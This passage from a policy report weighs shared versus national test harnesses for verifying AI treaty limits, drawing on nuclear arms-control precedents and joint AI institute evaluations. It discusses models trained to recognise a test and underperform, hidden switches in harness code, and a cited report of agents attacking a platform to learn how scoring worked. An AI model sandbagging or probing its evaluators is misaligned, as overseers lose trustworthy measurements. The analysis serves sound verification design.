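American observers came to Sarov in June 2009 for a three-day demonstration but were not allowed into the room with the device. They followed the measurements by telephone from a conference room and watched a video of them each afternoon. To check that the video was not an old recording, the observers asked the operators to smile and wave at certain moments, and gave them unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to hold up to the camera. They also chose which plutonium sample to measure next. Russian laboratories had already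 measured the samples by three methods, and American experts had checked the data.

These precautions were good evidence that the measurements took place when the Russians said they did, but they could not show that the device in the room matched the agreed drawings. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication will generally not give complete certainty and recommend many partial checks.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes that joint design by adversaries is "possible, though it requires a great deal of work". The experts met twice a year in the early stages, held monthly calls and emailed freely, but Luke thought they should have communicated more. Partly because of delays over budgets and policy, the project took so long that many of the original staff left. Its task was also unusually narrow, since the parties had settled the three questions in advance.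 Treaty parties would need to agree on a specification for their harness before their engineers could make similar progress.

Luke also noticed that the Russian information barrier resembled earlier American ones, although the Russians relied more on software. Luke attributes the resemblance mainly to both countries wanting to hide the same information. This is a small piece of evidence that separate national teams may arrive at similar designs without copying each other.

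No treaty has yet used any of these devices to check a warhead. Mayhew and colleagues blame the end of the Trilateral Initiative on a loss of political momentum, but they also list equipment authentication among the questions the initiative left open. The projects therefore show that rivals can design an instrument together, but not whether a government would accept an unwelcome result from one.

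### Instruments that contain programs

In *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, Benz and Tolk (2018) described authentication and certification as a continuing challenge after about 30 years of research. They found that programmable devices make both harder, because the same chip can do different things depending on its instructions. They proposed dividing the equipment into modules, so that each party can supply the ones it cares about most in a form the other can still trust. For a harness, the host state might supply the module that handles the weights, and the inspecting state the module that scores the answers.

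Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, warns that ordinary testing cannot find a "hidden switch", a feature that makes a device work correctly in tests and give false results in real use. Tolk recommends inspecting all the source code and buying parts anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. This includes the compiler, which could otherwise add a switch that does not appear in the source code.

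Details that seem harmless can also reveal secrets. In a warhead measurement, a short counting time suggests a strong radiation source. The time an AI model takes to write each token may similarly give a rival some idea of the model's size, so a host state might want the harness to hide this timing.

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz, of Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, describes a method for checking programmable equipment. The parties first agree on a complete list of what the equipment may do. At each stage of development, they check that it does everything on the list and nothing else. They compare the source code with the list, then the compiled program with the source code, and finally the program on the machine with the compiled program.

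The last of these comparisons is exact, because it detects even a single changed bit. The first two are what Brotz calls functional comparisons, in which people or software tools judge whether two different things do the same job. These leave some doubt, and in many cases the necessary tools are still being researched or do not exist. Brotz suggests measuring how good a tool is by planting alterations and counting how many it finds, and having one organisation run blind tests on another's work. Two treaty parties could test a shared harness this way before certifying it.

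The ease of copying software helps only with the exact comparison. The functional ones would be much harder for a harness than for AVNG, which only had to determine three things about a piece of metal. A harness may run hundreds of practice computers, and the model writes and runs its own programs during the test, so nobody can list in advance everything such a system will do. The parties could still apply Brotz's rule to the scoring program, which reads a record and returns a verdict, and keep the rest of the harness in a sealed network, where unexpected behaviour can do less harm.

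Joint certification would also have to keep pace with new AI models. The AVNG design was under discussion by 2001, and the demonstration took place in 2009. If joint certification of a harness took even a tenth of that time, developers could release several new models before the parties had approved a test for them. After approving one version, the parties can concentrate on the changes in the next, but a small change can affect other parts of the program.

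### Open Skies and the cost of unanimity

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members make unarmed observation flights over each other's territory. States have generally used their own aircraft and cameras, but only after the other members have certified them. This combines the two main arrangements, because each state builds its own tool and all of them approve it. The treaty limits how much detail the cameras may show, so certification has to confirm that a camera does not exceed that limit. According to the Heritage Foundation (2020), the images are unclassified and available to the observed state and the other members. Both sides can therefore examine the images themselves instead of trusting a device that shows only a red or green light.

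In 2018 Russia asked the other members to certify the Tu-214ON, a new aircraft with digital cameras. Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018) reported that the first stage, in May, covered the aircraft, its digital equipment and the ground systems that process its images. Inspectors joined four demonstration flights. In September, 72 experts from 23 states spent ten days on the final stage at an airfield near Moscow.

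Twenty-two delegations signed the final document, but the American delegation refused. Certification had to be unanimous, so the refusal blocked it. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018) quoted the Russian armed forces' newspaper as saying that the head of the American delegation gave no reason. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* notes that the members had already approved the camera in 2016 for two other Russian aircraft.

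TASS reported that Russia accused the United States of putting politics above the aircraft's compliance. The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018) gives background that makes the accusation plausible. Members of Congress had been taking a harder line on the treaty, complaining that Russia restricted American flights and was introducing new sensors. The United States signed on 24 September, 13 days after refusing, according to Russian Aviation's *US certifies Russian Tu-214 aircraft for Open Skies Treaty flights* (2018).

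The delay did little harm, but the case shows that a state can use the veto, which the Los Alamos researchers valued, for reasons unrelated to the instrument. With a shared harness, every software update would give each party another chance to do this, and a host state with a new model near the limit would have a strong motive. A treaty could reduce the risk by keeping the last approved version in force until all parties accept its successor, and by requiring any party that refuses an update to give a technical reason within, say, 30 days. But an old harness may underestimate a new model, so a host state could still gain by stalling.

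Certification did not prevent withdrawals from the treaty when the parties disagreed over other matters. The United States left in 2020, and Russia followed. The War Zone's *Russia Looks To Repurpose Surveillance Jets After Open Skies Treaty Exit* describes how the state company responsible for the Tu-214ON then looked for other uses for the aircraft.

### Inspectors who share instruments

Two organisations inspect civil nuclear plants in the European Union. Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission and enforce European law, while the IAEA's inspectors check that countries are keeping their promises not to make nuclear weapons. In 1992 the two agreed to duplicate less of each other's work. They share some instruments and divide some tasks, but the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusions about whether material is missing rather than simply adopt Euratom's.

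This works partly because the inspectors can see the data. Mayhew and colleagues explain that the information IAEA inspectors must protect is mostly commercial, such as the design of a plant's processes, and not military. The two organisations can therefore take readings from one instrument and evaluate them separately. They also have similar interests, since both want to know whether nuclear material has gone missing and neither owns it.

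For AI, the closest parallel is two inspecting states sharing a harness, such as Britain and Japan testing an American model. They could save money and expert time by running the test once, and each could judge the records for itself. Separate judgements would help if one state misread the records, but not if the shared harness had produced faulty ones.

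## Government institutes testing the same AI model

Governments have run joint tests of AI models, some with separately configured software and some with shared code. The partners were allies, the models were public and nothing depended on the scores. American and Chinese institutes have tested some of the same models separately.

### Three institutes and one model

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published the results as a pilot for international testing, and the exercise remains the closest thing to a trial of separate national tools. The teams used two software platforms for building harnesses, Inspect from the British institute and Moonshot from Singapore. Their experts met every week, and each team recorded its settings.

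| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Singapore's first score was still 6.5 points below the American one. The teams then shared their code and the records of their runs, read the records together, and traced the gap to differences in how the software picked out the model's answer and how many tokens it allowed for reasoning. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.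 In the invented break-in test, too, problems with picking out answers and with token limits made the model look weaker than it was.

This is good evidence for separate tools. A team with only one harness would have had little reason to doubt a score of 89.9. Under a treaty limit of 92 percent, the model would have passed with that score and been in breach with either of the other two. Having three scores also helped, because Singapore's stood out. With just two countries taking part, Britain and Singapore would have seen a gap of 4.9 points with no sign of which score was wrong.

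But the teams could tell from the gap only that something was wrong. They found the cause by sharing their code and records, which was easy because the model and the questions were public. Rivals testing an unreleased model on secret tasks would risk much more by sharing. They might not have to share everything, since a few disputed records would probably reveal a mistake in how the code found the model's answers.

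Debugging by comparison can miss faults, because people look hardest for problems behind a score that stands out and tend to stop once it agrees with the others. A fault common to all three harnesses would have gone undetected. The network discussed registering each experiment's methods in advance, which would at least make it harder to adjust a harness until it gave the expected answer.

The corrected scores still did not match exactly. The ± figures are about one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the gap between the American and British scores is √(0.5² + 0.6²), or about 0.8 points. The gap of 1.6 points is just over two standard errors, and it is probably not chance, because both teams used the same problems, which removes some of the noise. The reason may be that the British team seems to have used different worked examples from the other two teams, whose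 final scores were almost equal.

SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a model can answer questions about a text and recognise when the text doesn't contain the answer. For this test, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much the prompt mattered. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, and the model scored 9.4 points higher with it than with the British team's prompt. Neither team had made a mistake, so debugging would not have closed the gap, and neither would adding more questions.

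The teams' remedy was to report the range of scores that different prompts produce, but a treaty limit needs a single number. If the limit applies to the best a model can do, the American score is the right one, because it shows that the model could reach 82.7. In that case, separate national teams would be useful because they would compete to draw out the model's best performance as well as check each other's code. The highest score would count unless the host state could find an error in it, though it would be reduced slightly because the highest of several scores tends to be a little too high by chance.

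### Three institutes and one set of code

The network ran a second exercise in 2025, on models' performance in different languages. Its third, published in January 2026, came closer to a single shared tool. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams from Britain, Australia and the European Union tested two open models, labelled E and F, on hacking tasks. The teams used two public benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The code for Cybench came from the American institute, although the United States is not among the listed participants.

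The teams began with the same settings, including ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each team then varied a different factor, such as the prompt, the tools or the temperature (which controls how random the model's output is). Dividing the work saved effort but left no two national scores that could be compared.

The results show how much two faultless tools could disagree. On Intercode, Model E had mixed results on 49 percent of tasks, solving them on some of its ten attempts and failing on others. Model F had mixed results on 57 percent. A model that solves a task half the time will get different results on two attempts half the time. If two tools each gave Model F one attempt at every task, they could disagree on as many as 28 percent of the tasks by chance.

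Many runs also hit problems in the test environment. An AI scan of the Intercode records found that in about half of the runs, the model tried to open a file that was missing, damaged or in the wrong format. Almost all of the 40 or so hardest tasks had problems with internet access. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts. In one run, the model could not download a file because the practice computer failed to look up the web address, though the researchers could open the same file in an ordinary browser. In another task, four of ten attempts failed because the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

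A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. A stronger model might have worked around them, so the harness did not cause all of these failures, but the scores were probably too low.

Every institute that ran this code would have encountered the same wrong file name, so their scores would have matched and all been too low. The researchers found the faults by reading the records, not by comparing scores, and parties with a single certified tool could also read the records. A second harness on a differently configured network might have exposed the download problem. But if its developers had copied the tasks from the same benchmark, they would probably have copied the wrong file name too.

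Shared tasks can also make scores too high, because models may find the answers online. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), checked for this on Cybench tasks and identified three instances with OpenAI's GPT-5 and one with o3. Cutting off the internet would prevent this, but it would also break any task that needs a download. Two careful teams could choose differently, so a treaty specification would have to set internet access for each task.

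Parties could settle arguments about token limits by raising the limit until the score stops rising and setting it there. In the exercise, doubling the limit to 5 million produced almost no additional solved tasks, even though Model E had used up its tokens in about 81 percent of its failed Cybench attempts. Parties would have to repeat this process for each new model, because Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may make better use of extra tokens.

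Joint review missed an error in the published account, which lists seventy contributors. In the detailed results, Model E's score fell at higher temperatures and Model F's hardly changed, but the summary of key findings reverses the two models. An error in a document is less serious than a fault in a program, but this one shows that having many reviewers does not guarantee that anyone will check the summary against the detailed results.

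The other half of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, resembled a mixed arrangement. Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, and native speakers at the participating institutes judged the records in their own languages. Two AI graders also scored the records and disagreed with the human judges on 22 and 27 percent of tasks in Farsi, and on 35 to 40 percent in Telugu. The countries mostly judged different languages, so the exercise did not show whether two countries would reach the same verdict on the same record.

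### What the institutes have agreed on

In July 2026 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published its guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance keeps scoring fixed but lets prompts and settings vary with the aim of the test. Common scoring rules should prevent a repeat of the pilot's answer-finding problem on GSM8K, but not of its 9-point difference on SQuAD 2.0.

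The guidance does set rules for honest elicitation. Evaluators should try out prompts on one set of tasks and calculate the final score on another, because a prompt can fit the practice tasks too closely. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of tasks for tuning and the rest for the final score. This split makes a treaty test less precise. With 400 tasks, only about 100 might be left for the final score, which would raise its standard error near a 50 percent limit from 2.5 to 5 percentage points. States with larger task sets could reserve a smaller share for tuning.

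The network also recommends established platforms such as Inspect and Moonshot, because they reduce one-off programming mistakes and make results easier to repeat. The advice is sensible for most evaluators, but following it weakens the case for calling two national tools separate. If both states built their harnesses on Inspect, a fault in how Inspect runs tools or handles errors could affect both scores.

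The guidance mostly does not cover tests of AI agents, which use tools over many steps. A treaty limit on hacking would need these tests. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members plan to work on agents next.

The institutes have not settled how much information evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists repeatable tests as a point of agreement and what information to disclose as an open question. Canada's institute has since proposed sharing different information with different audiences. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* distinguishes three: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developers. Only vetted recipients would receive sensitive tasks and methods for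 getting past a model's safeguards.

Sharing findings works within a network of partners, but China is not a member, and a treaty would have to define what rivals must share with each other. Sharing detailed findings with the developer is also awkward, because they help it fix a dangerous model but could also help it prepare for the next test under the treaty.

### Rivals testing the same models

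Two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of its external safeguards so that the tests could run. Neither handed over its weights. Because the companies used different tests, their scores could not be compared. On questions designed to catch invented facts, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more mistakes. Which models score better could therefore depend on the scoring rule, since counting only mistakes would favour Anthropic's models and counting correct answers might favour OpenAI's.

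American and Chinese tests have one good overlap. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and a December 2025 evaluation by CAISI both include scores for R1-0528, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and they share three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Shanghai AI Lab | CAISI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 25.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 69.7 | 81.3 | 11.6 points |
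| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.6 | 89.0 | 5.4 points |

Shanghai AI Lab's score is lower on all three benchmarks. Chance could explain the gap on Cybench, because the lab ran each of the 40 tasks only once, which gives its score a standard error of about 7 points. Chance is a poor explanation for the other two gaps. The gap on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is about 2.7 standard errors, even without allowing for the fact that both institutes used the same questions. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if both institutes ran all of them, random error would be well under a point.

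The two institutes ran the model differently. Shanghai AI Lab used DeepSeek's online service, while CAISI normally downloads the weights of DeepSeek's models and runs them on its own servers. For the two knowledge tests, Shanghai used the default settings of the OpenCompass platform and took scores from the platform's public leaderboard where it could. Shanghai's table gives the same GPQA-Diamond score, 69.7, to an older DeepSeek model, V3-0324, so a copying mistake is possible.

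On Cybench, Shanghai used Inspect but stopped each run after 30 messages. Successful runs on hacking tasks in the institutes' third exercise averaged 28 messages, so a cap of 30 would have cut off a fair number of them. CAISI also used Inspect for its agent tests in 2026. The two rivals therefore already depend on the same British platform for some of their work, but their scores still disagree.

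The Chinese laboratory's other results make it unlikely that it marked down a Chinese model, though a treaty's opponents might suspect it did. R1-0528 has the highest Cybench score of any model in Shanghai's table, ahead of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both at 22.5. The strict settings probably lowered every model's score.

Such gaps matter because Shanghai AI Lab proposed a warning line at 40 percent of Cybench tasks. The lab measured R1-0528 at 15 points below the line, while CAISI measured it at 4.5 points below, or about two tasks. CAISI also scored two later Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, at exactly 40.0 percent. If Shanghai's harness had scored them 10 points lower than CAISI's did, as it roughly did for R1-0528, they would have been well below the line.

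Governments that get the same result on one test may still disagree about how capable a model is. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and reproduced the developer's own GPQA-Diamond score, to rule out errors in its set-up. DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put V4 level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier, partly because CAISI used tests that were not public and that DeepSeek had not reported. On one of these, in which a model translates programs into other programming languages, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Two states could run every shared benchmark correctly and still disagree about which benchmarks the treaty should use.

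The inspecting state may also need the developer's advice on how to prompt the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that this Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt published by its developer, Z.ai. The prompt asks for little more than an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Z.ai had a commercial reason to help others get good results from its model, but a developer subject to a treaty limit would have a reason to recommend a prompt that lowers the scores.

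Access to American models is less equal. CAISI tested several of them with some of the companies' safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. Shanghai AI Lab tested American commercial models only through their makers' online services. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an updated edition of the Shanghai study, included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If those services refused some of the hacking tasks, the Chinese scores would understate the models' abilities. Comparing the two sides' scores would reveal little about their harnesses unless a treaty gave both sides the same version of each model, with the same safeguards on or off.

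Allies sometimes avoid the problem by publishing one result. In July 2026 the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (unrelated to Singapore's platform). Moonshot AI had released the model but not yet its weights, and the way the model was hosted limited the tests the institutes could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a single set of scores. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. A harness that allowed only one attempt would have had about a 90 percent chance of missing that success.

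The joint assessment also shows that scores can differ even when the testers are not rivals. It gives GLM-5.2 24 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI had reported 21.4 percent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier. The difference is about two standard errors if both results are equally precise, and the institutes did not explain it. Parties with one certified tool could trace such a change only if they kept every version and setting, as with successive releases of a seismic package.

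Politics may make foreign scores hard to accept even when the method is sound. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a study of "American vs. adversary AI" in an announcement by NIST, the US standards agency. A Chinese official could reasonably have doubted the institute's neutrality after that. Yet on all three benchmarks in the table, the American institute gave the Chinese model the higher score.

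## Rigging, secrecy and mixed arrangements

The N-version programming experiments measured honest mistakes. The students and coding agents had no reason to get an answer wrong, and the researchers chose the inputs at random. A state that rigs a harness can choose when the harness gives a wrong result, so the failure rates from those experiments are a poor guide to how well two tools protect against cheating.

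Suppose one state's harness scores every model 5 points too low and the other state's harness is accurate. If each state uses a different set of 400 tasks, comparing their scores on one model detects the bias only 29 percent of the time. Averaging the gap over 20 models cuts its standard error from 3.5 points to 3.5 ÷ √20, or 0.8, which makes the bias obvious. A state cheating carefully would lower the score of only one of the 20 models, the one just above the treaty limit. The average gap would then be 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from noise.

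### Three ways to cheat

With separate national tools, a host state could bias its own harness so that its models get low scores. The inspecting state would still have its own result, but the host state could cite the low scores when it denied a breach. Other governments would see two conflicting scores, and the gap would not prove bad faith, since the American and British institutes got scores 9.4 points apart for the same model just by writing different prompts. The host state would find it harder to explain away bias in its scoring program if both states scored the same records.

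With one jointly certified tool, neither state has its own harness to bias. While the parties write the specification, either state can still push for choices that suit its models, such as a low token limit, but the other will see the proposal and can refuse it.

A hidden change does more damage in a shared tool than in a national one, because every state relies on the same false score and has no second result to check it against. Digital fingerprints expose changes made after approval, so anyone rigging the tool would have to do it before approval or tamper with the computer that runs it.

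Joint review protects against this less well than one would expect from the number of reviewers. If one of two states planted the change, only the other state's reviewers want to find it. If they have a 70 percent chance of finding it, they will miss it 30 percent of the time. With ten states, nine honest teams with the same 70 percent chance would all miss it about once in 50,000 times if their chances were independent, but a change that is hard for one team to spot is probably hard for the others too.

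With separate tools, someone would have to alter both harnesses in the same way to escape notice. That might take only one operation if both harnesses depend on the same software library.

A host state could also train its model to do badly on the test, without tampering with any harness. A single certified tool makes this easier, because the host's experts have read the code and perhaps the tasks. The model could learn to recognise the harness's standard instructions and give weak answers whenever they appear, even on new tasks. The best defence is a national tool that the inspecting state keeps secret. Some models may look for information about a test without any government's help. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluator METR, found that OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform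 Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

The choice of tool may matter less if another kind of cheating is easier. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will pick the step where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the chance of detecting a breach is roughly the chance of detecting it at that step. If the parties would catch a rigged harness 90 percent of the time but a substituted model only 30 percent, raising the first figure to 99 percent would barely change the overall chance of detection.

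### The price of a secret test

A secret test protects the inspecting state from a model trained to beat the test, but other governments have little reason to accept the result. The accused state can claim that the tasks were faulty or that the inspectors invented the score. The Soviet Union was in a similar position when the United States estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests using a formula whose constants the Soviets could not see.

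The inspecting state could make its findings easier to check by giving every party a digital fingerprint of the sealed task set before the test. If the host disputed the result, the inspecting state would show the tasks to experts from a third state, who could confirm that they matched the fingerprint. This would rule out a change of tasks after the test, though not a badly chosen set.

Showing the tasks to the host as well would be more convincing, but tasks can't be reused once the host has seen them. A state with 4,000 tasks that used 400 in each test and then revealed them all would run out after ten tests. If it revealed a random 40 of the 400 each time and kept the rest secret, it could run about 90 tests. A sample of 40 would still be a useful check, because if one task in ten were faulty, the sample would include at least one faulty task more than 98 percent of the time.

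The host state would have to let tasks it cannot read run on its most valuable model. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host examine the program that runs the test, but not the tasks. The program could run the tasks on the model without giving them access to its weights, and release very little information. The table shows how much information would leave the sealed computer in a test of 400 tasks. The last row assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, as in the institutes' joint hacking exercise.

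| What the program releases | Amount | What the inspecting state learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit | Only the verdict |
| Total score | Less than 9 bits | How close the model came to the limit |
| Result on each task | 400 bits | Which tasks the model solved |
| Full records of the runs | Up to a billion tokens | Whether the harness made mistakes |

A large model has hundreds of billions of weights, so nobody could smuggle out a useful part of them in a score. Full records are a greater risk because they may show how the developer taught the model to reason. Yet the government institutes found most of their faults by reading records, so a host state that releases only a score also prevents the other side from finding honest mistakes. The parties could agree to release a small random sample of records and any that two scoring programs scored differently.

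### Counting the checks

Secrecy and trust both become harder to manage as more states join. If each of n states writes its own harness and has to check every other state's, the parties need n(n − 1) checks. A single shared harness needs only n, one by each state.

| States | Checks with separate national tools | Checks with one shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
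| 10 | 90 | 10 |

The number of checks is a strong reason to prefer a shared tool in a treaty with ten members, but it is no reason to prefer one in a treaty between only the United States and China. Each update requires a new round of checks. If the ten states each updated their own harnesses four times a year, they would need 360 checks a year, compared with 40 for a shared tool updated equally often.

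The formula probably overstates the number of checks needed. A state needs to certify a foreign harness as safe only if it has a model for that harness to test. If only two of the ten states have such models, each would examine nine foreign harnesses, for a total of 18 checks. The other states might still want to examine a harness before they accept its findings, but they could rely on an ally's review.

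More tools also produce more conflicting results. If ten faultless tools each use their own 400 tasks to test a model whose true score is 48 percent, and the limit is 50 percent, each tool has a 21 percent chance of wrongly reporting a breach. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or 91 percent. A treaty with many members therefore could not accept a result from a single national tool as proof of a breach.

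### Can a proof replace a second program?

The newest argument for a shared tool is that AI has made formal verification, a much stricter kind of check, practical. Engineers state mathematically what a program must do, then prove that the code does it on every permitted input. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs came to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries*, 2026), and the work took a few weeks (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's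 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

Nobody can read 180 million lines, but a proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that a proof checker is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, even one an AI model made up. A state could therefore accept a proof written by its rival's AI if the proof passes the checker on the state's own computer.

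This would greatly weaken the case for a second harness under a treaty. Two scoring programs proven to meet the same complete specification must give the same verdict on every record, so comparing them could not reveal a coding mistake. A full proof would also expose a hidden switch, because code that behaves differently under a secret condition does not meet the specification. Since the Anthropic proofs apply to compiled programs, a similar proof about a harness would also catch changes made by a dishonest compiler.

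The proofs so far cover much less than a harness would need. According to EconoTimes, they apply to 239 specific entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of a particular type of computer. Under those conditions the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but they may have other bugs. For example, a scoring program could run without crashing and still wrongly mark solved problems as "not solved".

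Google DeepMind has proved more demanding properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app, including that the two sides can verify each other's identity (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, *AlphaProof Code*, 2026). AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but people still have to trust the specification and a description of how the processor works, which together run to about 26,000 lines. At 100 lines an hour, an engineer would need 260 hours, or about six and a half working weeks, to read them. Rival governments could manage that, though agreeing on every line would take longer.

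A proof shows that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is right, or even that it requires much. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which an AI model writes programs in a language with a built-in proof checker. On a set of simple coding problems, the checker accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 1.9 percent of those had a proof tied to the separate specification. About 95 percent included no statement of what the result should be, because the method's example prompt had none. The checker had confirmed only basic points, such as that the program would finish.

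The researchers' own method required every proof to refer to the specification, but 11 percent of the programs on one set of problems and 15 percent on another still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program should find the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the answer is not negative. A program that always answers 0 meets that specification, and a checker will accept the proof.

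A second program written to the same specification would not help, but the second team could help by critiquing the specification. Each state could collect records that should count as solved and records that should not, then check that the specification classifies them all correctly. Vempaty and colleagues describe a similar method, which tests whether a specification rejects answers known to be wrong.

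Some parts of a harness cannot be proved correct, because nobody can specify mathematically what makes a prompt draw out a model's best performance or what makes an AI grader's opinion of an essay correct. A proof also cannot show that the chosen tasks measure the danger that worried the negotiators. Baker and colleagues warn that technical rules, such as a maximum score on a benchmark, may not fully capture a policy goal such as preventing harmful capabilities.

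### Who builds the computer

A proof about a program gives little assurance if the other side has tampered with the computer that runs it. Proposals for verifying AI agreements deal mostly with this hardware.

For devices that monitor a data centre, Baker and colleagues lean towards a single design shared by all parties. It would be as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. The host state would scan the devices and take apart a random sample.

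The researchers divide the work differently for the computers that run tests on a model. The inspecting state would supply, guard and operate a small cluster of chips, so it could trust the results. The host state would control everything that left the cluster, including any storage devices the inspectors carried, so it could be sure its weights stayed inside. The researchers also suggest backup tests on separate chips with different tasks, which is an argument for a second harness if it does not copy the first one's questions.

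The British AI Security Institute has tried the kind of sealed chip technology that Scher and Thiergart suggest in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software. However, partners in a pilot do not attack each other's hardware as rival states might. Baker and colleagues cite the chipmaker Intel, which counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in this and related security technology from Intel itself and its competitor AMD. Scher and Thiergart call computers that both sides trust "a tall order", but stress that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not ready.

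They also suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could test a model and report only the result. This would help with elicitation, because the AI tester could keep trying new prompts without showing a person anything secret. A fixed program in a sealed computer cannot come up with new prompts, so it may underestimate what the model can do. But the two states would first have to agree on the AI tester, which seems harder than agreeing on a harness because people cannot read a model's weights as they can read code. AI graders also tend to favour models that resemble them.

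Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. They cite a survey that found no single technique good enough to show that a chip is free of tampering by a highly capable adversary. Their design works in four steps:

1. A device on every cable between the data centre and the outside world computes digital fingerprints of the data that passes through.
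2. The device sends only the fingerprints to the inspecting state. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and has no processor, gives the host state a copy, so the host can check that nothing else gets out.
3. When the device needs random numbers, the two states produce them together with a coin-flip protocol. In the usual form of such a protocol, each side locks in a secret number before either reveals it, and they combine the two, so neither can control the result.
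4. Later, the inspecting state picks some fingerprints at random, and the host has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, 3,200 random picks have a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them.

The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. But the device would only record what enters and leaves a data centre. The design does not specify how to decide whether a model complies with a rule, so the parties would still need a test harness.

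A harness could borrow the idea of letting each side watch the connection. The host state's computer would run the model, and the inspecting state's computer would hold the tasks, the practice computers and the scoring program. Only text would pass between them. No foreign code would run beside the weights, so the host would have much less to certify. But the host would see every task as it arrived, so the inspecting state could not keep its tasks secret after using them.

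### One specification and two programs

In the simplest mixed arrangement, the two states agree on a specification and each writes its own program to meet it. Running both programs on the same records and comparing the results will catch most programmers' mistakes and a hidden change in either program. It will not catch a mistake in the specification, and it may miss mistakes that both states' coding models make.

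A common specification also gives the host state a detailed guide to the test, so the host can train its model to do badly on that kind of test without reading the other state's code. To make this harder, the parties could publish the scoring rules and let each state keep its tasks and prompts secret.

If machine-checked proofs of scoring programs become practical, this arrangement will add little to scoring. Separate programs will be more useful for the parts of a harness that engineers cannot easily prove correct, such as the software that starts practice computers.

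### One run, scored by both sides

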